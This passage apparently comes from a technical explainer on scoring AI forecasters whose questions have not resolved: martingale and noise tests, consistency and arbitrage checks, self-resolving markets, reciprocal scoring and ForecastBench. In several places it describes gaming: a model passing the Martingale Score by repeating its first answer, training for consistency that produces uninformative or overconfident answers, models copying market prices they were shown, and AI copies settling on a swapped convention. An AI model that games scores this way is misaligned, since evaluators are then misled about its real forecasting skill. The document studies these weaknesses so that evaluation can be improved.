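The models overreacted to the data. Excess movement was positive and the slope was negative at every step, whether the prompt named the chemicals, gave them generic labels or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and trees. Beliefs moved roughly three times as much after the first batch as they did later. These first moves were larger than the gain in certainty could justify, even though the first results are often the most informative and can warrant a large move.

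Measurement noise can make a rational forecast appear to move too much. Suppose a model's belief stays at 60%, but each estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each apparent change includes the errors in both the old and new estimates, so noise adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the expected movement at every update. After 50 updates, noise has added 0.25, which equals the total movement expected from a rational forecast that starts at 50%. Because every update adds noise, asking for updates more often will make the forecaster look less rational.

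Noise also makes the slope negative. If an estimate is 5 points too high, the next change will look 5 points too low, so high estimates will seem to be followed by falls. This bias can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. It could explain a finding of overreaction, so Akke and colleagues corrected both measures.

For the slope, they used the estimate from one step earlier to predict each change. That estimate's error isn't part of the change, so it can't create a false relationship between them. For movement, they relied on an error in one estimate affecting two consecutive changes in opposite directions. A rational forecaster's true changes are uncorrelated, so if consecutive changes tend to have opposite signs, the researchers can treat the pattern as noise, calculate how much movement it adds, and subtract it.

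They tested the corrections on a simulated forecaster that followed Bayes' rule perfectly, after adding noise to its reported beliefs.

| Measure | Correct value | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | 0 | 0.024 | −0.001 |

Without the correction, both tests would have wrongly indicated that this forecaster overreacted. With it, neither result differed significantly from zero. The models in the study still showed overreaction after the correction.

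The movement correction is probably too lenient. A forecaster that overreacts to one result and then reverses itself also makes consecutive changes in opposite directions, so the correction treats some of that real mistake as noise. But the method assumes that errors in successive estimates are unrelated. If GPT-5-mini misread a model's reasoning in a similar way for several rounds and then stopped, the correction would miss part of the error.

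An evaluator who can query a system directly can reduce noise more simply by asking for each forecast several times and averaging the answers. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance of the noise by 90%. If the answers differ a lot, that is also worth reporting, since people who use the system will usually see only one of them.

The three studies found different biases under different conditions. Models responded weakly to headlines, overreacted to experimental results, and became more entrenched when they reasoned without new evidence. The models also differed in age and size. An evaluator therefore can't correct a system's forecasts by assuming that all language models update too little or too much, and has to test that system on the kind of question and evidence it will face.

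### Forecasters that pass without being accurate

A forecaster that never changes its forecast passes every test based on the martingale property. If its monthly forecast on the infection question stays at 50% for ten years, its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero. A sceptic who buys a ticket can only sell it for the same price. Every change is zero across many questions, so the slope is zero too. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a forecaster can ignore evidence and still pass, because its forecasts are the same as those of a rational forecaster who never saw the evidence.

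A forecaster can change its forecast without learning anything about the question. Suppose a system starts at 50% and tosses a coin repeatedly, moving up 25 points after heads and down 25 after tails, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Its forecasts form a martingale, and on average its movement matches its reduction in uncertainty. But it ends up completely certain, and if the question has nothing to do with the coin, it is wrong half the time.

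If some questions do resolve, the evaluator can add the outcome to the end of each series as a final forecast of 0% or 100%. This catches some bad forecasters. If a system always forecasts 90% for events that happen 60% of the time, its average excess movement will be 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24 per question. But a system that forecasts 50% for everything still passes, because the test can't detect errors in forecasts of 50%.

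Failing one of these tests is therefore more informative than passing it. A system that passes may still have no skill at predicting infections, so the evaluator also has to score its forecasts of each new survey.

He and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to improve their Martingale Score. The same problem would arise in training, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating its first answer. The researchers propose checking whether such training also improves the Brier score, but that check requires at least some questions with known outcomes.

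## Checking whether forecasts on related questions fit together

Testing how a forecast changes takes time because the evaluator has to wait for updates. An evaluator can look for contradictions in a single day by asking a system several logically linked questions at once. In the earlier example, the system gave a 30% chance of an event by 2060 and a 40% chance of an encouraging report next week. If it also gives 55% after an encouraging report and 20% after a discouraging one, its answers imply a forecast of 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 34%. The evaluator can tell without waiting until 2060 that at least one of the four answers is wrong, because 34% doesn't match the original 30%.

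*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an automated test for AI systems. The test measures a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it.

### The guaranteed profit

Suppose exactly one of two candidates must win a runoff, and a system gives each a 60% chance. A trader can replace these probabilities with others. The trader's profit on each question is the log loss of the system's probability minus the log loss of the replacement.

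If the trader moves both probabilities to 50%, the forecast for the winner gets worse. Its log loss rises from −ln 0.6 to −ln 0.5, so the trader loses 0.182 nats. The forecast for the loser improves because the probability of that candidate losing rises from 40% to 50%, so the trader gains 0.223 nats. Overall, the trader gains 0.041 nats whoever wins, without needing to know anything about the candidates.

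The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee in this way. It is zero when the answers are consistent. If a system gives probability *p* to an event and *r* to its opposite, the metric is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)]

Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a violation if the profit is at least 0.01 nats, which is about what answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation would give. The metric penalizes contradictions about near-certain events more heavily. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057 nats.

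### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

The researchers started with 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market site Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All of them resolved in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-4o combined the questions into linked sets. It also rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid linking unrelated ones, such as SpaceX's value and the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A further step rejected sets with faulty logic. Each forecaster answered every question in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one answer to match another.

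The table shows the ten checks and how strongly violations of each correlated with forecasters' Brier scores. A high positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
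| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
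| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(all three) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the two conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. On news questions, forecasters that violated the negation check more were slightly more accurate, even though negation is the simplest check and usually the first one people think of. Results on the expected-evidence check, which detected the contradiction about 2060, were almost unrelated to accuracy.

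These correlations are imprecise, because they come from fewer than 15 forecasters, several of which used the same model with different prompts. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.87. Better models also tend to do better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. (A second measure of inconsistency, based on a significance test, did better, with 0.85 and 0.66.)

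### Questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also built a set of 900 questions whose answers nobody could yet know. The questions resolve by the start of 2028 and include whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The researchers combined them into 3,000 linked sets, 300 for each check. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, violated the negation check 49% of the time and the conditional check 66% of the time.

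These questions have no answers to leak into training data yet, though a developer could still train a model to pass the checks.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the 2028 set before and after training it on news questions that had resolved. The training made the model more accurate, and its average violation fell by 15%. (The paper's main text gives 44%, but its detailed results for the ten checks show 15%.) Violations of the "and" check fell by 75%, but violations of the negation check rose by 46%, so an evaluator who used only the negation check would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

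### Results from newer models

The closest replication is *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model received 60 days of returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events, such as a small rise the next day or any fall.

They searched for the most profitable set of bets on all 14 answers together, instead of running separate checks. This finds contradictions that smaller checks miss. If a system gives three rival candidates a 40% chance each, any two of the answers are compatible, but all three add up to 120%. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if answers pass the full search, no further test of the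 same answers can show that they are incoherent.

Andrews and Sarkar measure profit per unit staked, which also gives a minimum for the system's largest error. In the runoff example, a trader who bets 50p against each candidate makes 10p whoever wins. At least one of the two 60% answers must also be wrong by ten points or more, because together they exceed 100% by 20 points. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On a typical stock, at least one of the Mistral model's 14 answers was therefore wrong by about 20 points or more.

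Models that were more consistent were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But next-day stock returns are so hard to predict that a forecaster does well by staying close to past frequencies. Erratic answers worsen both consistency and accuracy on such a task, and little else distinguishes the models, whose Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The correlation could be much weaker on questions that require knowledge of politics or science.

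The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 at each distance, almost four times the next-day figure. The long-range questions had more complicated wording, so distance may not be why the profit was higher.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models' forecasts follow from their beliefs about hidden facts, as forecaster A's did in the funding example. In one task, Potash gave a model a news source's track record and asked in separate conversations how likely the source was to be careful, how likely its claim was to be true if the source was careful and if it wasn't, and how likely the claim was to be true overall. Potash generated the records from known probabilities, so every question had an exact correct answer.

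Models now rarely fail simple checks, such as whether their probabilities add up to 1. On the harder test with hidden facts, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from those implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 did considerably worse. Longer reasoning was not associated with better consistency.

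Potash measures these gaps in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for forecasts near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08, but its direct answers missed the correct probability by an average of 0.34. Even where its answers agreed to within 0.1, the average error was 0.25, which a consistency check could not have revealed. Part of that error is unavoidable, because some of the records described rates only in words such as "usually".

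### What happens when someone optimizes for consistency

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, removing their contradictions might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program asked the model a linked question, found the trader's most profitable corrections, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. They repeated this up to four times. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds.

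| Check used for correction | Violation of that check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 before, 0.004 after | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 before, 0.002 after | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 before, 0.007 after | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation almost eliminated contradictions of that kind, but it created others and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two corrections helped slightly. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

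The negation result is surprising because a proof shows that removing contradictions helps. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which shows that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves their total Brier score however the questions turn out. In the runoff, moving both forecasts from 60% to 50% lowers the total from 0.52 to 0.50. But the score for the winner gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.25, while the score for the loser improves from 0.36 to 0.25. The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total, and the program kept only the answer to the original question. If a model handles original questions better than reversed ones, mixing the two answers will make the kept answer worse. This probably explains at least part of the result.

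Dragonevskiy trained small models so that a trader could not profit from inconsistencies between their forecasts. In half of the first runs, the models collapsed into giving uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented this without reducing accuracy on the tasks. At 7 billion parameters, however, the models were almost perfectly consistent but also almost totally confident on most questions. A model that answers 99% to one question and 1% to its opposite passes the negation check whether or not those answers are accurate.

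Cautious answers can also hide a forecaster's ignorance. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because giving 50% to A and 50% to B given A implies 25% for both together, not 50%, and a trader could make 0.069 nats from the mismatch. But a forecaster that treats every basic question as an independent coin toss, and answers 25% when asked about two together, passes all ten checks.

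The correlation between consistency and accuracy therefore applies to forecasters that nobody has optimized for consistency. Training can break the correlation, and so can choosing a prompt, because an evaluator who tries 50 prompts and keeps the one that gives the most consistent forecasts has also optimized for consistency. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one conversation almost eliminated its contradictions. An evaluator could easily mistake that for better forecasting, when the model may only have made its answers consistent with each other.

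### When the check is worth running

A contradiction is one of the few errors that an evaluator can prove on a question that will never resolve. For example, an evaluator could ask for the probability that more than a quarter of Americans had caught the coronavirus, then ask what that probability would be given each possible result of the next antibody survey. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. An evaluator learns little from consistent answers, because one system could answer 90% and another 10% without either contradicting itself.

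Consistency checks also help find a single system's weak answers. In Potash's tests, each model's less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, because when a direct answer and an implied answer are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Which of the two was more accurate varied by model. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct and implied answers were far apart, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer was usually more accurate.

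An evaluator should ask each question in several wordings to rule out noise before attributing inconsistent forecasts to a system's beliefs. Potash found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's came mostly from answers that varied with the wording, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's persisted across wordings. The size of the gap also depends on how the probability is obtained. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured a negation violation of 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B when using the probabilities of the model's first output token, and 0.122 when the model stated a number.

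The checks can also expose a system's sensitivity to irrelevant details, even when no outcome is known. When Andrews and Sarkar added a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, GPT-OSS-120B's answers became significantly less consistent. A remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects.

The conditional checks have the best record for comparing systems, provided that no developer has trained on them. An evaluator can keep some types of check secret and compare the results with accuracy on questions that do resolve. Potash's 1,590 prompts cost only $1 to $70 per model. But the checks can no longer separate the strongest systems well. Potash found no significant difference in consistency between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and separating most pairs of systems that close will require comparing some forecasts with actual outcomes.

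## Using later forecasts and other stand-ins for the outcome

An evaluator who can't wait for an outcome can sometimes score a forecast against a *reference forecast*, usually one made later or by someone better informed. The formula is the same cross-entropy used for partly true claims, with the reference probability *r* in place of the resolved fraction. If a system's forecast is 30% and the reference forecast is 55%, the system's loss is −0.55 ln 0.3 − 0.45 ln 0.7, or 0.82 nats.

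### What the reference has to know

As with a judge's verdict, a forecaster does best by reporting the average value it expects the reference to take. That average matches the forecaster's own belief if the reference is based on everything the forecaster knows and on correct reasoning. A rational forecaster's own next forecast is such a reference, because its successive forecasts form a martingale, meaning that it expects its next forecast to equal its current one on average.

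If the reference forecast isn't based on the forecaster's evidence, the forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than their actual belief. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each independent piece of evidence points the right way 80% of the time. A forecaster sees one piece, which favours yes, and now believes 80%. If the reference is based on only one different piece, there is a 68% chance that this piece also favours yes and the reference will be 80%, and a 32% chance that the reference will be 20%. The average is 60.8%, so the forecaster should report 60.8% instead of 80% to get the best expected score.

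| Evidence behind the reference | Best report for a forecaster who believes 80% |
|---|---|
| The forecaster's piece and one more | 80% |
| One other piece | 60.8% |
| Five other pieces | 74.3% |
| Ten other pieces | 78.5% |

A reference with enough evidence of its own is almost as good for scoring as the true outcome, so it matters less whether it also includes the forecaster's evidence.

A good reference also removes luck from the comparison. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, one forecaster says 30% and another says 40%. The first forecaster scores worse against the outcome whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. With a reference of 30%, the first forecaster wins by 0.022 nats every time, which is also its average lead against outcomes. But if the reference is wrong, adding more questions with the same error won't correct the ranking.

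### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses the final forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters take part one at a time, and each gives one probability based on all the earlier forecasts and some private evidence. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes, so nobody knows who will be last. The market then scores everyone against the final forecast, except the last few forecasters, who receive a flat fee.

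The market pays for improvement. If the previous report was *q*₀, the new one is *q* and the final one is *r*, the forecaster earns

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)]

A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if the final report is 80% and loses 0.06 if it is 40%. Repeating the previous report earns nothing.

The flat fee is there because a forecaster near the end could mislead the reference. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes 49% but could credibly claim 99%, followed by a final forecaster with almost no evidence. If the first is honest, both say about 49% and the cross-entropy is 0.69 nats. If the first lies and the second believes it, both say about 99% and the cross-entropy falls to 0.06, which is a better score. A system scored against its own later forecast could improve its score the same way, by forecasting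 99% now and 99% again next year.

The lie stops helping once enough later forecasters bring evidence of their own. Suppose each later forecaster has independent evidence that is right 80% of the time. The liar's expected loss is 0.11 nats if one forecaster follows, 0.53 if three do and 0.85 if four do. Honesty has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, so it is the better choice when four follow.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a general version. Whatever a forecaster reports, the gap between its true belief and the final report it expects has an upper limit, which shrinks by a constant factor with each additional forecaster in between. Guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point takes 21 later reports when the evidence is right 80% of the time, and 149 when it is right 60% of the time. These are worst-case figures, but they show that a market may need many forecasters when a question has only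 weak evidence.

The market's designer therefore chooses how many of the final forecasters get the flat fee. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report, it lasts for 100 reports on average. If the last 20 forecasters get the fee, each forecaster still has an 82% chance that its payment depends on its report.

Under these rules, honest reporting is an approximate *equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone else is honest, a liar can gain at most a small amount. With enough forecasters between the liar and the reference, the liar gains nothing. The proof treats each forecaster's possible evidence as a finite list, so there are only finitely many believable lies. Each lie reduces accuracy by a fixed amount, while the benefit from misleading the reference shrinks as more forecasters are added, so eventually the loss from every lie exceeds the benefit.

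The proof needs several assumptions, most of which also appear in proofs about ordinary prediction markets. Forecasters must be perfect Bayesians who are indifferent to risk, share the same starting beliefs, and know all this about each other. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw. Given the true answer, each forecaster's evidence must be independent of everyone else's. Srinivasan and colleagues add the assumption that no forecaster's evidence is extremely weak or extremely strong.

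Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI systems. Ten systems that learned from the same articles don't have ten independent pieces of evidence. If the articles share an error, the final report will probably contain it too, and the market will reward the systems that moved toward it. The assumption of shared starting beliefs is also doubtful. Forecasters D and E in the funding example disagreed about the research method only because they started from different beliefs, and a market full of forecasters like E would penalize D even if D was right.

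### Manipulation and other equilibria

If a market settles at its own price on a known date, a manipulator can push the price up just before then. In an ordinary market, other traders can profit by correcting the price because the market eventually pays out according to the outcome, but here there is no outcome to settle on. Closing the market at random reduces this risk. If 5 of 100 forecasters are manipulators, there is about a 5% chance that one of them makes the final report. Someone who moves the market from 50% to 90% also loses 0.51 if the final report is 50%, although a person with enough at stake might accept that loss. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final reports or, if the organizer has enough trusted forecasters, having them report last.

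Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone expects everyone else to say 50%, saying 50% is the best response. Rewarding improvement makes this unattractive, because forecasters who all repeat the same number earn nothing (except possibly the first). But if everyone swaps yes and no, they earn the same as they would by being honest. If the reference were always a fixed, even number of reports ahead, forecasters could also earn unlimited amounts by alternating between 0% and 100%, but a single fixed reference prevents this.

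Srinivasan and colleagues consider the swapped equilibrium implausible because strangers would have to coordinate on it. This argument is weaker when the forecasters are copies of one AI model, because they might all settle on the same convention without communicating.

There is little experimental evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, tested an earlier kind of self-resolving market in a laboratory experiment and found that people traded much as they did in an ordinary one. Their explanation is that the question is the only thing all traders can be expected to notice, so each trader takes it at face value and expects the others to do the same. This suggests that people don't automatically settle into meaningless agreement, but one laboratory experiment is weak evidence about how determined manipulators or AI systems trained to maximize their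 payments would behave. Srinivasan and colleagues leave tests of their own design to future work and describe results from related methods as mixed.

### Predicting another group's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method, in which an organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The method can be used for causal questions, which ordinary scoring can't handle. For example, forecasters can estimate deaths from a disease with and without an immediate government mask mandate.

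The other group doesn't know more than the forecaster, so the argument for honesty is instead that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to study the question carefully. Karger and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this argument with three people who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without trying, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If one of them always does the serious modeling and the other two know it, only the answer of 500 million remains stable.

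A forecaster who believes 20% but expects the other group's median to be 5% should report 5%. Karger and colleagues respond that there is little reason to expect bias from forecasters with strong records, but nobody has a strong record on questions about the next century. They have a better answer to the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

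Their first study tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On a standardized error scale where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third. The first two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.40).

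On a second measure, which used five percentiles of each forecast, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy (*p* = 0.03). That measure is hard to interpret because it added up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome. Forecasters could improve their expected score by giving the same number for all five percentiles, so the measure favours forecasts that are too narrow.

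The more serious limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The study shows that people work about as hard to predict a good panel's forecasts as to predict real outcomes, but not that a panel stays good when its members are rewarded only for predicting another panel's forecasts.

The second study came closer to that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly for 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of their judgments, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to their view that a three-week stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy.

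The teams' forecasts agreed with each other but were too low. Their combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was only about 15%.

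*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for comparing ways to reduce catastrophic risks. The experiments give some reason to expect that forecasters would make an honest effort on such questions, but they can't show whether the forecasts would be accurate.

### ForecastBench and copied prices

ForecastBench has used prediction-market prices in two ways, first as a stand-in for the outcome and later as a baseline. In the original *ForecastBench* paper, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored each forecast on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast on the previous day. Once the question resolved, they used the real outcome instead. They argued that the crowd forecast was a reasonable stand-in because crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

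That reasoning is weaker for questions that are years from resolving. Suppose the price on a platform implies a 10% chance of a human landing on Mars by 2030 and doesn't move for months. A system that copies the price gets a perfect provisional score of 0, while one that forecasts 4% gets 0.0036. If nobody lands by then, the final Brier scores are 0.01 for the first system and 0.0016 for the second, so the ranking reverses.

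Even in a well-informed market, today's price is usually the best simple prediction of tomorrow's, because a good price is a martingale. A system that can see today's price can therefore score well against a later one simply by repeating today's.

ForecastBench included recent market prices in some of its prompts, so many systems could see them. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models mostly repeated these prices. The forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. At the time, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

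A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree, but so many exact matches are hard to explain without copying. People used the prices too. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, quotes a superforecaster who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

ForecastBench's main leaderboard now scores market questions only after they resolve. It takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. It then converts the average difference *d* into an index:

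100 × (1 − √(*d* + *C*))

Here *C* is the market's average Brier score, which was 0.077 in August. A forecaster who matched the due-date price on every question would have a *d* of zero and an index of 72.26. The price in the prompts was ten days older and slightly less accurate, so a forecaster who repeated it would get 70.93. *The copier line* recommends publishing that figure as the score for adding nothing to the price in the prompt.

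| Forecasts on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.93 |
| The price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's top system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price helped the baseline models a great deal, but they would have done even better by repeating it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than an entry that copied the price would have.

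A stricter test covered 527 forecasters and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. It compared them with the market price on the due date, which no forecaster saw in a prompt, so one that copied the older price exactly could also have failed. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.022 and 0.017 in Brier score, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Neither result remains significant after correcting for 527 tests.

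*The copier line* argues that these two results should be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That argument is fair for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had already ranked first on much of the same data.

The index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' score on market questions as 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although their forecasts were made in 2024. Newer questions had been harder for the market, which raised *C* by 37%. An evaluator comparing results from different months should use *d*, the difference from the market, instead of the index.

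Removing the price from the prompt helps only if the system can't find it elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues warn that more capable models may look up prediction markets without being asked. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". That may be a sensible way to forecast, but an evaluator can't use the result to judge how the system would do on a question without a market.

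### Judgment by a future panel or AI

When there is no market, an evaluator can name a judge who will assess the question later. Today's systems might predict the probability that a panel of epidemiologists, or the most trusted AI system available, will assign to the infection question in ten years. A future AI is an attractive judge because it could read everything the original forecaster read, plus ten more years of research, and do this for thousands of questions.

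The judge may still lack information the forecaster had. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has a 90% chance of being true, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the main evidence will be lost and the judge will say 50%. The forecaster's best report is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. Archiving the forecaster's sources would reduce this problem.

When forecasters predict a judge's conclusions, their scores can also reflect how well they know the judge. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted the conclusions a researcher would reach. Their combined forecasts did surprisingly well, but only among people close to the researcher's network. Those people may have been better forecasters in general, or may have known how the researcher thinks. An AI system that has studied a future judge's published opinions could have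 that second advantage.

An AI judge may share the forecaster's mistakes, especially if the same company built both or the judge learned from the forecaster's outputs. If thousands of copies of a forecast end up in the judge's training data, they could sway the judge towards ruling that the forecast was right. People with a stake in the verdict could publish misleading material for the judge to read, and a developer could tune the judge to favour its own earlier systems. An evaluator can reduce these risks by using several judges with unrelated origins and mixing in questions whose answers are known but secret. Judges that do well on those questions may still be less reliable on questions nobody can check.

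Catastrophic risks create another bias, because some outcomes would leave no one to score the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2050, made up of 6% before a scoring panel is due to meet in 2040 and 4% afterwards. The panel will meet only if the disaster hasn't happened by then, which the forecaster considers 94% likely. The probability of disaster given that the panel meets is 0.04/0.94, or 4.3%. A forecaster who wants the best score should report 4.3% instead of 10%, even if the panel is honest.

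### Claims that no finite evidence settles

A future judge can settle a claim by decree, but for some claims no amount of observation would justify a final verdict. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, start with two easier cases. "Bob will die" is verifiable, because if it is true, people will eventually find out. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, because if it is false, people will eventually find out. A bet on the first can pay £1 when Bob dies, and a bet on the second can pay £1 immediately, provided the holder returns it if Bob dies.

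A thousand years of peace wouldn't prove the claim that "from some year onward, there will never be another war," because a war could still follow, and a war wouldn't disprove it, because permanent peace could begin afterwards.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh turn claims like this into a game. The person holding the bet names a starting year, such as 2100, and an opponent who doubts the claim names a later year, such as 2150. The bet then pays £1 if there is no war in 2150. Each player may also name several years. The original bet is therefore an option that the holder can exchange for a bet on a particular starting year. The opponent can then turn that into a bet on a particular later year. This final bet resolves on a known date, even though the original claim never does. The price of the original bet is what people will pay to play the game.

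Checking a claim against the years seen so far and updating the payment each time can give the wrong payment forever. For example, the claim "some number is at least as large as every other number" is false, but it is true of every finite list of numbers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once claims can contain four alternating layers of "there is some" and "for every", no computable payment rule approaches £1 for every true claim and zero for every false one. Nor does any computable scoring rule always approach the log loss that the forecaster deserves.

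The game avoids this result by rewarding something slightly different from truth. In an idealized market where every possible trading program starts with some money, the price of a claim approaches £1 if some program can win the game against every opposing program. If the claim about war is true, its price will approach £1, because one of the programs will happen to name the right starting year. But a more complicated claim can be true and have a winning strategy that no program can compute, in which case its price may never approach £1. Real traders would also have to pay for the work of finding good moves, which would distort the price, and they would have to wait until the named years had passed.

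This differs from *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that sets prices for bets on these statements and revises them over time. Roughly, no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits against those prices. For example, if distant digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give about a 10% chance that a particular one is a 7. It also learns to treat its later probabilities as more reliable than its current ones, which is the idea behind using a later forecast as a reference.

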